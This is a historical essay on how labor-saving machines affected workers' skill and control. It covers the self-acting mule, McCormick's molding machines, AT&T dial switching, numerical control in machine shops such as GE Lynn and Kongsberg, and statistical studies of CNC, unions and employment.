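A spinning mule has a carriage that rolls out from a frame, stretching and twisting cotton fibers into thread, and then rolls back while the thread winds onto spindles. By the early nineteenth century an engine drove the outward movement, but a spinner still pushed the carriage back and guided the winding by hand. This took strength and skill, and a mill could not run for long without its spinners.

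According to Cuca's *Industrial Change and the Progress of Labor in the English Cotton Industry*, the Combination Laws made unions illegal until 1824, and cotton workers' strikes in those years mostly failed. Parliament then repealed the laws, expecting less unrest, but unrest increased. Mill owners facing a spinners' strike hired the inventor Richard Roberts to build a mule that would do the spinner's part by itself, and he patented it in 1825.

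Aurich and Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, report that spinners' pay had not risen before the invention, so the owners, who wanted to break a strike, were not simply reacting to more expensive labor. After the new machine appeared, pay for work on the hand mule fell.

Andrew Ure, who admired the factory system, stated openly in 1835 that the aim of every improvement in machinery was to do without human labor or make it cheaper, by replacing men with women and children, or trained artisans with ordinary laborers. Marx, though a critic of the system, agreed with Ure about the aim and thought that strikes regularly led to new machines.

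The self-acting mule still needed a skilled man to adjust it as the spindles filled and watch the quality of the thread. In Lancashire this was the minder, who usually ran a pair of mules with the help of piecers, assistants who joined broken threads. He supervised the piecers and paid them out of his own piecework earnings. Employers could have saved money by promoting piecers at lower pay. Employers and piecers tried to undermine the arrangement but failed, and Lazonick (1981), in *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique*, refers to his 1979 study of the mule for these attempts. His wage figures for the 1890s imply that a minder in Oldham, a center of coarse spinning, earned slightly more than twice as much as his senior piecer.

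One reason was the minders' union, which negotiated wage lists that set standard piece rates for a whole district. Employers and workers then moved pay up or down by 5 or 10 percent as trade changed. Procter and Toms summarize Lazonick as arguing that the lists helped well-organized workers impose their demands. But employers also had reasons to keep the lists. When every mill paid the same rates, none could start a price war by cutting wages, and the lists gave employers some protection against collective slowdowns. The minder also did the work of a foreman, since he lost money when his piecers were idle.

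The wage lists limited competitive selection by binding rival mills to the same terms, but they did not end it. A mill could still buy inferior cotton, whose threads broke more often, which made more work for the minder at the same rate. The spinners' union observed in its report for 1888 that most disputes had once concerned old machinery but now concerned bad work of this kind.

So employers got the self-acting mule, but not the workforce Ure had promised them. The mule reduced the manual skill that spinning required, but the minder's pay and authority did not fall in proportion. Local markets and the local balance of power both mattered in Lancashire, and Adler (1990) notes in *Marx, Machines, and Skill* that Braverman's critics have pointed to both as forces that can limit deskilling.

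A later machine, the ring frame, replaced the mule altogether, and it spread faster in New England than in Lancashire. Lazonick calculated that ring frames saved labor costs in both places, and that these savings explained very little of the difference in how fast they spread. Procter and Toms dispute the idea that strong unions caused the British industry's long decline.

### McCormick's molding machines

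Molders in an iron foundry shape the sand molds into which workers pour molten metal. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new and largely untested pneumatic molding machines at his reaper works in Chicago, at an estimated cost of $500,000. He was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders and wanted to use the machines to "weed out the bad element among the men," by which he meant the skilled workers who had organized the local union. The political theorist Langdon Winner tells this story in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), drawing on the historian Robert Ozanne.

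Unskilled laborers ran the machines and produced worse castings at a higher cost. The company abandoned the machines after three years, but by then the union had been destroyed, which Winner says was the machines' purpose.

This is stronger evidence of motive than most of Noble's, because the words are those of the man who bought the machines. It is weaker evidence that McCormick knowingly paid extra for control. He could not have been sure in advance that an untested machine would make bad castings, and he may have expected it to save money as well as break the union. The company may also have abandoned the machines simply because they didn't work. Winner says that the new castings cost more, but not how much more, so his account doesn't show what McCormick paid to get rid of the molders.

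McCormick also had other ways to fight the molders besides the machines. On May 4, 1886, the Chicago Herald reported that a crowd including molders had gathered the day before, and that a speaker on top of a freight car had urged them to show McCormick he could not keep non-union men at work. A bomb exploded at Haymarket Square that evening. Winner himself insists that the story makes no sense apart from the police repression of Chicago's labor movement in those years. An employer with non-union men available and the police on his side might have beaten the molders even with the old equipment. No rival account of the episode has become well known, so the case still depends heavily on Ozanne's research.

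### Telephone operators at AT&T

AT&T was the largest employer in the United States by the 1920s, and more than half of its workers were telephone operators, nearly all of them young women. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, had invented a machine to do this in 1889, allegedly because a competitor's wife was the local operator and was redirecting his calls. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

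Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found AT&T's delay in adopting automatic switching puzzling because the company had money, made its own equipment and knew all about the invention. Their evidence on AT&T's motives for automating comes from the company's archives, especially a 1917 memorandum by the engineer Bancroft Gherardi and an internal history written in 1937. These documents mention the growing complexity of manual service, a shortage of qualified operators and rising wages. AT&T's engineers expected automatic switching to reduce the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent.

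Feigenbaum and Gross checked part of this explanation against census records and the dates when cities changed to dial service. AT&T did not automate sooner in cities where more young women already had jobs, as it should have if competition for workers had been driving the change. But telephone work had accounted for a fast-growing share of young women's employment before the change, so the shortage seems to have come from the company's own growth. AT&T had also made the shortage worse by hiring only women who met narrow requirements. In his memorandum, Gherardi also weighed the severity of the "labor problem", a phrase that might have included union trouble as well as scarcity.

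In trials in the early 1900s, automatic switching equipment was neither materially cheaper nor better than human operators, and it took roughly another decade to match their speed and accuracy. By 1917 AT&T was recommending automatic switching, but only for local calls in large cities with several exchanges.

The rest of the business had also been built around the operators. They helped confused callers, timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing. Dial service needed new telephones, directories and accounting methods, and customers had to learn to dial. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, and a dial with ten numbers could not handle names until engineers put letters beside the numbers.

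Feigenbaum and Gross express the difficulty in a simple model. Each activity in the business, such as billing, involves a task of its own and also depends on switching. Suppose the activity would cost 1 before any savings. Automating either task saves α/2, and doing both tasks by the same method, whether by hand or by machine, saves β. The cost per activity is then:

- 1 − β if people do everything,
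- 1 − α/2 if the company automates switching alone,
- 1 − α − β if it automates everything.

With α at 0.2 and β at 0.15, these come to 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating switching alone raises running costs, even before the company pays for the machine. Automating everything makes the business much cheaper to run but requires new equipment throughout, so the company may reasonably wait until the technology improves or the market grows.

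The model bears on one part of the drift claim, that people can't readily change direction. AT&T's managers wanted to replace operators but for years could not do it profitably, so in this case the difficulty of changing direction kept people in their jobs. But by the same formula, if a fully automated company gave switching back to human operators and changed nothing else, its cost per activity would rise from 0.65 to 0.90. Feigenbaum and Gross do not discuss going back, but their reasoning suggests that a choice managers made freely, and for reasons they wrote down, could become very expensive to undo.

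The size of each market explains much of the remaining delay. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 1,000 subscribers has about half a million and a city with 45,000 has more than a billion. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, which makes automation far more valuable in a city. By 1940, 98 percent of the fifty largest cities in their sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those ranked below five hundredth. Staffing also mattered, since some independent companies had used Strowger's switch in small rural exchanges that were hard to staff around the clock.

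The role of competition is less clear, because AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of the period. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991, under different commercial arrangements. But the state ran the telephones in both countries, so these comparisons cannot show what competing companies would have done. Based on evidence from cement plants, Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition would have slowed automation by leaving each company with fewer customers to spread the cost over.

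AT&T eventually got what it wanted. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the switch to dial cut the number of operators by about 36 percent according to Feigenbaum and Gross's table, although their text describes the fall as nearly 50 percent. Operators' unions took their case to Congress but did not stop the change. In a companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that women who were operators when their exchange switched to dial were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later. Employment among later generations of young women did not fall, because offices and service businesses hired them instead.

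### How historians choose their cases

Winner admitted that the McCormick story seemed "almost conspiratorial." He chose it because his argument was easiest to understand where one person's intention had taken physical form. Historians also have reason to prefer such cases because conflict leaves records. A strike produces letters between managers, police reports and newspaper stories, whereas a company that buys a machine because its competitors have one may leave little more than an invoice. Histories of bitter disputes could therefore make it seem normal for employers to buy machines to defeat workers, even if most bought them for other reasons. The records may also stop too early. Ure wrote only ten years after Roberts's patent, so a historian who relied on him would miss the minders' later success.

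One way to avoid this problem is to count events instead of choosing stories. Aurich and Dittmar compared reports of strikes in *The Times* with patents, by industry and year, from 1790 to 1850. Each additional strike report was associated with 1.2 percent more patents in the same industry, and 2.3 percent more in textiles. The link in textiles became much stronger after Parliament legalized unions, and it held when they controlled for wages and output. This makes it less likely that Roberts's mule was an isolated case. But newspaper strike reports are also records of conflict, and patents show what inventors proposed, often long before any mill bought it.

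A historian can also explain the choice of cases in advance. Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist?*, predicted that unions covering many occupations would accept automation, because most of their members would keep their jobs, and that single-craft unions would fight it. Parker then compared American industrial unions with New York's newspaper typographers between 1950 and 1975. The industrial unions cautiously accepted automation, while the typographers held it off for more than a decade. Two cases can't prove the rule, but readers can see what evidence would have counted against it.

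The most useful addition to the sample would be machines that changed who held power without anyone planning it. Winner described one, the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It reduced the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it profitably. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the original developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner still did not regard the result as an accident, because agricultural research at public universities had already favored large farms for decades.

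## Shop-floor studies and plant surveys of deskilling

Company archives record what managers hoped a machine would do, but often little about what happened once workers were using it. To find out who controlled the work after numerically controlled (NC) machines arrived, researchers had to visit machine shops or survey them. Most studied deskilling, which can mean either that a job requires less skill or that a worker loses skill. Boeing sometimes put very skilled machinists on NC production machines, and one of them said he felt as if his head were asleep. He still had his skill, but the job no longer required it. Nearly all the evidence from machine shops concerns the skill that jobs required.

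Managers mostly wanted to move planning from the shop floor to the office. Earl Lundgren, who studied seven Midwestern shops in the late 1960s, concluded that all of them intended to move as much of it as possible. Noble brought together several studies of this kind in the later chapters of *Forces of Production* and added interviews with managers and operators. Managers expected the program tape to give them cheaper operators, control of the pace of work, and an objective standard for each job.

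### Tape time and feed dials

Tape time is how long a machine takes to run its program. Managers at several plants used it to set the standard for a job, with an allowance for loading and unloading. Under older methods the standard was an estimate that workers could dispute, but tape time was "black and white," according to a manager at the machine builder Kearney and Trecker. Boeing calculated it to the hundredth of a minute.

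But the machines seldom ran straight through their programs. Operators still had to correct for uneven castings and worn cutters, and now also for programmers' mistakes. One operator told Noble that the standards were ridiculously high and that the only thing the machines could produce automatically was scrap. Some managers came to accept that tape time alone was an unrealistic standard, while others went on using it.

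Mistakes on the tape could also be dangerous. John Glavin ran a $300,000 boring mill, a machine for enlarging holes, at a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania. On one job the tape moved the table sideways while a two-inch drill was still seven inches deep in the metal. The machine threw the drill fifty feet across the shop, knocking off a helper's hat. After that Glavin made sure he understood the tapes, although operators supposedly had no need to read them. He told the story in 1967 to his union's newspaper, which had an interest in printing it because it was campaigning for higher grades on NC machines.

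But managers also concluded that numerically controlled (NC) machines needed skilled operators. TRW, an engineering company in Cleveland, had bought NC machines partly to reduce the skill it needed. TRW, Boeing and the lathe manufacturer Warner and Swasey all later raised the grade and pay of NC operators, because an unskilled or inattentive operator could ruin valuable parts or wreck the machine. Other firms paid skilled operators extra unofficially and kept the formal grade low. Noble presumed they hoped the machines would someday need less skill.

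Grades are therefore an unreliable guide to the skill a job requires. Adler (2004) adds in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production* that employers often classify complicated work as unskilled because the people who do it have low status, and that workers who act together can force managers to upgrade a job.

Some numerical control (NC) jobs were simpler. A small shop in Lincoln, Nebraska, put a man with an intellectual disability in charge of a machining center, and the manager praised his patience in watching every step. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, sent researchers to small metalworking shops and to makers of farm equipment, aircraft and cars. OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* reported that running an NC machine in these firms was less challenging than conventional machining,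 but maintaining one was more challenging.

Operators also kept some control over speed. NC machines had a feed override dial that let the operator slow down or speed up the cut. Supervisors at TRW noticed that operators on all shifts had set it at 80 percent of the programmed rate. Operators at Cincinnati Milacron also chose 80 percent, and those at Brown and Sharpe in Rhode Island chose 70. The operators were pacing, an old practice in which workers agree informally on how much to produce.

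With the feed dial at 80 percent, a cut that should last 60 minutes takes 75. TRW's managers responded by programming the feeds at 120 percent, so that a dial set at 80 gave 96 percent of the intended speed and the cut took 62½ minutes. Managers at Brown and Sharpe programmed at 130 percent, which with the dial at 70 gives 91 percent, or about 66 minutes. Managers got back most of the lost time as long as operators didn't turn their dials down further.

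Some managers locked the dials, which would have settled the matter, but operators needed the dials to make good parts. At Hamilton Standard in Connecticut, managers installed switches that disconnected the dials without the operators' knowledge. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, operators used a screwdriver to shift the face of the dial so that it read 100 percent when the machine was running slower.

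An operator may slow the feed to avoid ruining parts rather than to hold back output. The Boeing machinist said that without overrides the parts would all have been scrap. At TRW, the better evidence of an agreement among operators is that so many had chosen the same feed setting.

Much NC programming was simple, and Noble asked two managers at a Connecticut plant why operators didn't do it themselves. They said operators would have to know how to set speeds and feeds. Noble replied that operators probably already did this on conventional machines, and the managers nodded. They then said operators couldn't understand the programming language, and he replied that operators often read the tapes to see what was coming. The managers smiled at each other, and one said, "We don't want them to."

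### The General Electric pilot program

The Lynn plant is the best-documented case of managers who twice changed their minds about this. It made aircraft engines and had about ten thousand industrial workers. The company graded NC lathe operators at R-17, two levels below operators of conventional lathes, although both groups often made the same parts. In October 1964 the NC operators walked out after discovering that two of them were secretly getting the higher rate, which managers had been using to persuade individuals to produce more. The whole plant went on strike in January 1965, and after 28 days the company agreed to pay the higher rate to everyone on the NC lathes.

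It did not concede control over the work. Managers judged the machines by the percentage of working time they spent running under the tape, and aimed for 80 percent. This was a poor measure of output, because an operator could raise the percentage by cutting more slowly. If a part takes 12 minutes of cutting and 3 of handling, the tape runs 80 percent of the time and the operator makes four parts an hour. If he turns the feed down to 80 percent, the cutting takes 15 minutes and the tape runs 83 percent of the time, but he makes only three and a third parts an hour. Operators understood this. For example, they ran slow roughing programs on finishing work to stretch a twenty-minute job to an hour and a half.

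Other workers decided that if managers treated them as button-pushers, they would just push buttons and let the machines make scrap. By 1968 the company had 52 NC machines at Lynn, worth more than $5 million, and the area around them had the plant's highest scrap rate and lowest productivity. A team of managers studied the problem and largely blamed how management had designed the jobs.

The company responded with the Pilot Program, which began that autumn with 21 operators on seven lathes. They had no foreman, took lunch when it suited the work, helped to correct programs, and received a 10 percent bonus. Managers told the union that they didn't know how much responsibility operators would want and had set no limits. They were also abolishing piecework in the engine plant and hoped the program would make this easier for the union to accept. The union was interested in the bonus and wanted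 any gains to lead to a permanent higher rate.

The first results were mixed. When managers interviewed participants and supervisors in March 1969, one manager said that quality had improved and another that it was lousy. In June 1970 the company let the group schedule its own work, do its own paperwork and refuse faulty parts from earlier stages of production. The operators took on nearly everything except discipline, which they did not want. Noble reports that output and machine use improved immediately. In 1971 the company extended the program to about sixty operators and gave the original members a 16 percent bonus.

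By then corporate headquarters was worried. In a memorandum, its manager of employee relations asked what it would mean in the long run to delegate management's responsibilities to hourly employees, "especially in a unionized plant," and whether the company was paying too much. In September 1972 the Christian Science Monitor published an admiring article that raised the question of whether a whole plant could run itself. According to a Lynn manager, this article was the first thing his superiors confronted him with when he went to New York to defend the program.

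The company told the union in 1972 that it could find no significant saving in labor costs and no improvement in quality or machine use. It was still measuring machine use by tape time, which would have fallen if an operator found a faster way to cut a part, unless he filled the saved time with more parts. But the union had no figures from before the program, because the company had failed to supply them, and the mix of parts had changed since.

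Estimates of the program's cost varied widely. The manager who ran it had calculated a net saving of $190,000 in 1970. In 1974 another manager put its cost at $800,000 a year. That is more than $13,000 for each of the sixty operators, and a 16 percent bonus would come to that much only if they earned over $80,000 a year. The estimate must therefore have included something besides the bonus, which Noble does not identify.

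In March 1974 the company announced that it would withdraw from the program. It then agreed to continue it on a trial basis but brought back foremen and fixed lunch hours, which removed most of what the operators valued. It ended the program in 1975 and phased out the bonuses by 1979. Pacing and walkouts returned, output fell, and the area became a bottleneck again.

Noble concluded that General Electric had given up profitable production to preserve its power. The memorandum and the company's complaint that it could not manage "this type of operation" support his conclusion. But without reliable figures, nobody can show how much profit the company gave up, or that it knew it was giving up any. The union wanted to extend the program and its bonus to the rest of the building, so the company had to consider that expense as well as its authority.

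A case at General Foods is stronger on this point. At its dog-food factory in Topeka, Kansas, teams of workers took over many of the foremen's decisions. Unit costs fell by 5 percent and the company saved about $1 million a year, but it still retreated from the scheme. Business Week reported that managers and staff felt threatened, including engineers who resented workers doing engineering work. They were protecting their own positions rather than the company's control over labor, so a company's managers do not always share the same interest.

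Other managers saw less danger. R. D. Grimes, a vice president in General Motors' assembly division, visited Lynn in 1972 and reported less scrap, no grievances and better use of the machines, but also rising absenteeism. He urged GM to try something similar, and it did the next year. Grimes liked, among other things, that problems could be solved without the union's grievance procedure.

### Operators who edited programs in Norway

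During the 1970s manufacturers began building computers into the machines' controls. This later form, computer numerical control (CNC), let operators change a program at the machine. But managers at Lynn often locked the controls so that only supervisors and programmers could make changes. If a program failed at night, after the programmers had gone home, the machine might stand idle until morning.

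Noble found a different arrangement when he visited Norway in 1978. The state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg had about as many employees as the Lynn plant, made similar aircraft parts and turbines, and used the same types of CNC machines. Its operators had all learned to program, and they routinely edited the programs by changing the order of the cuts, adding or removing operations, and sometimes restructuring the whole program. When a batch was finished, the operator pressed a button to produce a corrected tape, which went into the factory's library once a programmer had approved it. Programmers still did most of the work on highly complex aircraft parts. One programmer said he did not mind the changes because the operator knew best how to get the most out of his own machine.

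In 1971 the Norwegian Iron and Metalworkers' Union hired the government's computing center to study the new technology on its behalf, without employers taking part. The project produced textbooks for shop stewards and a new post, the data shop steward, who examined each proposed system before managers installed it. He looked especially for features that would let managers measure individual workers, and he usually found some. The union assigned a second man to make sure the data steward did not start to think like a technician and lose touch with the shop floor.

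Kongsberg shows that operator editing was practical on machines like those at Lynn, but not how much of the difference between the plants was due to the union. The state owned the factory, the law gave unions a right to information, and the union was powerful in a small, cohesive town. Noble considered the arrangement unusual even for Norway, and much of his information came from participants in the union's project.

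Unions in the United States occasionally won control of programming too. In 1960 General Motors installed a simple NC drill at a Fisher Body plant in Detroit and gave the programming to a production engineer. The United Auto Workers objected that planning the cuts had always been toolmakers' work. The umpire who settled contract disputes ruled for the union in 1961. He reasoned that if the company could take away this task in the name of efficiency, it could take away any other. A union official recalled that a good deal of work then came back to the toolmakers. When the union made a similar demand at Ford several years later, managers refused and moved the programming back to the office.

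### Comparisons across plants

*Automation and Skill* (Adler and Borys, 1989) distinguishes three generations of this research on numerical control (NC) alone. Accounts of managers' intentions tended to find deskilling. Later researchers compared plants, and sometimes countries, to learn why the same kind of machine led to different jobs.

In one of the best-known comparisons, published in 1983, Hartmann, Nicholas, Sorge and Warner studied British and West German plants that used CNC machines, matched by plant size and batch size. The German plants more often left programming to shop-floor workers, while the British plants more often gave it to a separate planning department. West Germany had many more workers with a full apprenticeship, and its foremen and engineers had often served one too, which made it easier to share the work. The matching makes it unlikely that plant size or batch size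 explains the whole difference, though a handful of plants cannot represent two countries.

In 1986 Maryellen Kelley reviewed her own and other people's case studies from several countries and found no overriding pattern of deskilling, but also little evidence of a general rise in skill requirements. What happened to jobs depended on the form of the technology, the system of industrial relations, how the firm had previously organized work, and whether it ran into unexpected technical problems. The last two factors are easy to overlook. TRW and Boeing raised the grade of their NC operators because they found the machines less reliable than advertised, not because they had changed their minds about workers.

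Kelley also distinguished three management policies: Taylorist scientific management and two that allowed workers to participate, one centered on the technology and the other on the workers. Kongsberg seems closest to the worker-centered policy. Lynn tried at least two policies within ten years, with many of the same people and machines.

Case studies can't show how common each outcome was, because researchers may choose plants for being unusual. Kelley therefore surveyed production managers at a random sample of manufacturing plants in 21 industries in 1986 and 1987 to find out which plants let blue-collar workers program their machines. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) presents the results. Kelley used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same. The factors included technology and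 markets, pay and promotion systems, relations with unions, and the size and complexity of the organization.

Small plants belonging to small firms were the most likely to have machinists do the programming, even when they resembled larger plants in their technology and markets. This surprised Kelley, because economists who divide the labor market into good and bad segments usually expect better jobs in large firms. The finding fits what the tool-shop president B. Kuttner had said about needing an experienced machinist in charge. A firm with ten employees may also have no full-time programmer or planning office to take over the work.

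Managers rather than operators answered the survey, and they may have described company policy instead of what happened at night. The survey also covered each plant only once, so it can't show whether a job required less skill after the plant bought its first NC machine.

Blue-collar and white-collar workers often shared the programming in American plants. Kelley (1989), in *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, concluded that neither strict Taylorism nor control by workers described the general trend there. The arrangement at Kongsberg, where operators revised what programmers had written, gave operators an unusually large share of this work.

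In another study, Kelley found that plants used programmable machines most efficiently where production workers did more of the programming. Unionized plants were also significantly more efficient than others. If worker programming raised efficiency, managers who kept operators away from the programs made their plants less efficient, as Noble believed managers at General Electric had. But the efficient plants may have been better run in other ways too, such as in training their workers. Although workers at these plants may have had more interesting jobs, there were fewer workers per machine.

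The unions' own researchers put more weight on bargaining. During the Lynn dispute, a union researcher asked how other local unions had fared with NC machines. Pay had stayed the same or fallen, and he attributed the difference to each local's power and skill in negotiation. The International Association of Machinists reached much the same conclusion after studying 22 plants in 1969. Unions have an interest in this finding, but it concerns pay and grades, which union strength can affect directly. It is weaker evidence about the skill the work required.

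### Critics of Braverman

These varied results cast doubt on Braverman's prediction that most jobs would lose skill. The sociologist Michael Burawoy criticized him for looking only at what managers did. In the 1970s Burawoy took a job in a machine shop where another sociologist, Donald Roy, had worked thirty years before. In Roy's account, a superintendent demands 25 or 30 parts by eleven o'clock, and a workmate remarks that the superintendent is not going to get what he wants.

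In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), Burawoy described how machinists treated piecework as a game. They tried to beat the standard by enough to earn a bonus, but not by so much that managers would cut the rate. He argued that by playing the game they consented to work hard, so managers had little need for threats. Events at Lynn support him to some extent, since the company got scrap when it pressed its operators and apparently better work when it left them alone. A defender of Braverman could reply that managers set the stakes and could end the game. Machinists could play it only because they controlled the speed of their machines, and managers had hoped to take that control away with NC.

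Andrew Friedman and Richard Edwards thought Braverman had treated one method of control as the only one. Friedman contrasted direct control, which resembles Taylor's system, with "responsible autonomy," in which managers offer workers discretion and status to win their loyalty. One government workshop tried something similar after only two of its 49 machinists volunteered, reluctantly, for NC training. It gave the two white jackets and a tiled floor, and several others then asked to join. Edwards described a historical shift from personal supervision to control through machinery, and later to control through written rules, job grades and promotion ladders.

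General Electric used nearly all of these methods in Lynn within about ten years. This supports Friedman and Edwards, because a theory that expected only Taylorism would miss much of what the company did. Braverman's defenders can answer that managers still chose among the methods. The company granted autonomy when scrap and idle machines became too expensive, and took it back over the union's objections. That reply works less well for written rules, which also bound managers. General Motors had to return programming to its toolmakers because its contract required it.

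Paul Adler (1987) made a different criticism in *Automation and skill*. He argued that the newest research from several countries pointed toward upgrading, because firms that introduced automation effectively usually needed more skill from their workers. Braverman's readers might reply that this claim covers only firms that automate effectively, and that General Electric ended the Pilot Program even though it may have been an effective way to run NC lathes. Adler also thought that researchers needed a broader idea of skill, one that included responsibility. By that definition, someone who watches a $250,000 machine for signs of trouble may have a more skilled job than a machinist on a cheap manual lathe, even if he makes fewer decisions about the cut. Much of the dispute about NC depends on whether such responsibility counts as skill.

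Upgrading also need not continue once it has begun. *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation*, a study of a single industry, found that skill requirements rose between 1950 and 1980 and then began to fall. In the later period, people in more automated workplaces had less autonomy and needed to think less about how to do their work. This is a reason not to assume that a trend from one period will continue into the next, though it does not refute Adler's claim about industry in general.

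Operators at Kongsberg edited NC programs, while managers at Lynn locked operators out of similar machines. This difference is hard to reconcile with technological determinism, which implies that NC brought its own way of organizing work. The evidence from machine shops counts equally against the idea that managers simply get what they want. Many wanted cheap operators and a pace that nobody on the floor could change, but they ended up paying for skilled operators, and they programmed the feeds at 120 percent because they expected someone to turn them down.

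## Statistical studies of automation, unions and skill

The closest statistical test of the machine-tool story is *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022). Unlike Kelley's survey, it covers several decades, using official statistics to follow seven American metalworking industries from 1968 to 2007. The economists revised the working paper in June 2024, and a journal accepted it in 2025.

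### Exposure to computerized machine tools

Firms that bought CNC machines may have differed from other firms in the first place, for instance because they were growing faster. Boustan and colleagues therefore estimated how far CNC could have spread in each industry without looking at what American firms bought:

1. They took each industry's mix of machine tools, by value, from a 1958 survey of metalworking plants. Aircraft makers, for example, relied heavily on boring machines.
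2. For each type of tool, they calculated how much of the value of Japanese, German and Italian exports since 1971 consisted of CNC machines. By 1985, CNC models made up 95 percent of Japan's lathe exports but only half of its exports of boring, drilling and grinding machines.
3. They multiplied each tool's share of the industry's 1958 stock by the CNC share for that tool, and added up the results.

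Suppose half of an industry's tools in 1958 were lathes and half grinding machines, and CNC models have since made up 80 percent of lathe exports and 30 percent of grinding machine exports. The industry's exposure is then half of 80 plus half of 30, or 55 percent. The actual figure for aircraft in 1990 was 38 percent, and for motor vehicles it was about ten points lower. In the few years with data on the machines in American plants, industries whose exposure grew faster had usually installed more CNC machines.

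Boustan and colleagues left out American exports because American toolmakers might have been responding to the firms whose workers were in the study. This doesn't remove American influence completely, since about 40 percent of Japan's machine-tool exports went to the United States, but Boustan and colleagues argue that Japanese builders designed mainly for small firms at home.

Boustan and colleagues then asked whether industries whose exposure rose faster also changed more. They report most results in log points, which are hundredths of a natural logarithm. Small changes in log points are nearly the same as percentages. A rise of 9 log points is about 9 percent, a fall of 12 is about 11 percent, and a rise of 17 is about 18 percent. The table gives the estimated effects of a 10-point rise in exposure, including the estimates they got when they added controls or dropped an industry.

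| Outcome | Main estimate | Alternative estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker | up 9 log points | up 6 to 16 |
| Labor's share of value added | down 1.6 percentage points | no clear fall after controls for imports or for workers' age and race |
| Production employment | down 12 log points | down 11 to 23 |
| Employment of male college graduates | up 17 log points | no change without precision mechanisms |
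| Employment of non-union workers | down 16 log points | down 6, and not statistically significant, without motor vehicles |
| Employment of union members | no change | from down 11 to up 22 |

The results for productivity and production jobs are the most reliable. Seven industries are not many, and figures for the same industry in successive years are not independent, so the uncertainty is probably greater than the published margins of error imply. The estimates also changed a great deal between drafts. In the 2022 draft, total employment rose by 25 percent and employment of college graduates by 86 percent, according to *Labor Market Effects of Machine Tool Automation*, a summary by NBER, the research bureau that issued the paper. In the 2024 version, total employment fell by a small amount that could be due to chance. The abstract of the journal version, *Computerized Machine Tools and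 the Transformation of U.S. Manufacturing* (2025), still reports higher productivity, fewer production jobs and protection for union members.

The combination of fewer workers on the floor and more graduates elsewhere in the firm roughly matches what Braverman expected when managers move planning into an office. But education is a crude measure of skill, and it can't show what happened to the machinist's job. Boustan and colleagues cite plant-level studies with conflicting findings on this. Keefe found in 1991 that shops adopting CNC replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders, while Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw found in 2007 that plants with CNC required more skill from the operators they hired.

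Workers' skills did not simply fall with the number of jobs. A 10-point rise in exposure went with a 2.5-point rise in college enrollment among men without a bachelor's degree, from an average of about 5 percent. Other workers moved to different jobs. Boustan and colleagues compared 722 local labor markets between 1970 and 2000 and found that the more exposed areas lost metalworking jobs but gained about as many in other manufacturing and in trade.

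Their local estimate is too large to apply to the whole country. Average exposure rose by 4.8 points, which by their estimate would have eliminated metalworking jobs equal to about 5 percent of the population. The actual loss was about 3 percent.

### Union members and job losses

In the early 1970s, about 45 percent of workers in the metal industries belonged to a union. As CNC spread, employment fell among non-union workers but not, on average, among union members. This is the most important finding for the labor-process argument because it suggests that workers' power changed how the machines affected them.

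The evidence for this difference is weaker than the averages suggest. The margin of error for union members runs from a loss of about 16 log points to a gain of about 17, so a loss as large as the non-union one is barely possible. The results also depend heavily on motor vehicles, the industry with the highest union membership and the lowest exposure. Without it, union employment rises with exposure, and the non-union loss is small and uncertain. Union members did better than non-members in every version of the estimate, but whether they kept their jobs or gained new ones depends on which industries the sample includes.

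Boustan and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Unionized firms may have adopted CNC more slowly, which would mean that organized workers influenced which machines firms bought. Or these firms may have adopted it at the same pace and agreed to protect their existing workers, in which case the unions would have changed only who bore the losses.

Boustan and colleagues suspect that the unions won job protection. After a 1950 agreement between General Motors and the United Auto Workers, industrial unions generally supported new technology in return for security and other benefits. When the company planned to install CNC machines at its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in 1984, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees but did not oppose the machines. This fits Parker's account of industrial unions, but it doesn't settle whether unions protected jobs, because the employment data count workers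 by industry rather than by plant. Boustan and colleagues call for research on whether individual unionized firms adopted the machines more slowly, and whether firms moved production to their non-union plants.

The later spread of industrial robots offers a rough comparison. By then only about 10 percent of American metalworkers belonged to unions, and economists found that robots reduced employment there. In Germany and Japan, where unions and employment protections were stronger, they found either no loss of jobs or a gain. Those countries differ from the United States in many other ways, so unions may explain only part of the difference.

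### Wages and the direction of invention

If technology followed a path of its own, the price of labor should have little effect on what engineers invent. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues tested this in *Induced Automation Innovation* (2024), using patents from 3,236 firms between 1997 and 2011. They searched European machinery patents for terms such as "robot" and "numerical control," and counted a technical category as automation if such terms were especially common in it. They could then apply these categories to patents worldwide.

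Firms that invent such machines mostly sell them to other firms, so the relevant wages are those their customers pay. Hémous and colleagues had no customer records, so they estimated each firm's markets from the countries where it had patented machinery before 1995, and then averaged low-skill wages across those countries. If one German robot maker sells mainly in France and another mainly in the United States, and low-skill wages rise faster in France, the first should start to invent more labor-saving machines than the second, although both face the same conditions at home.

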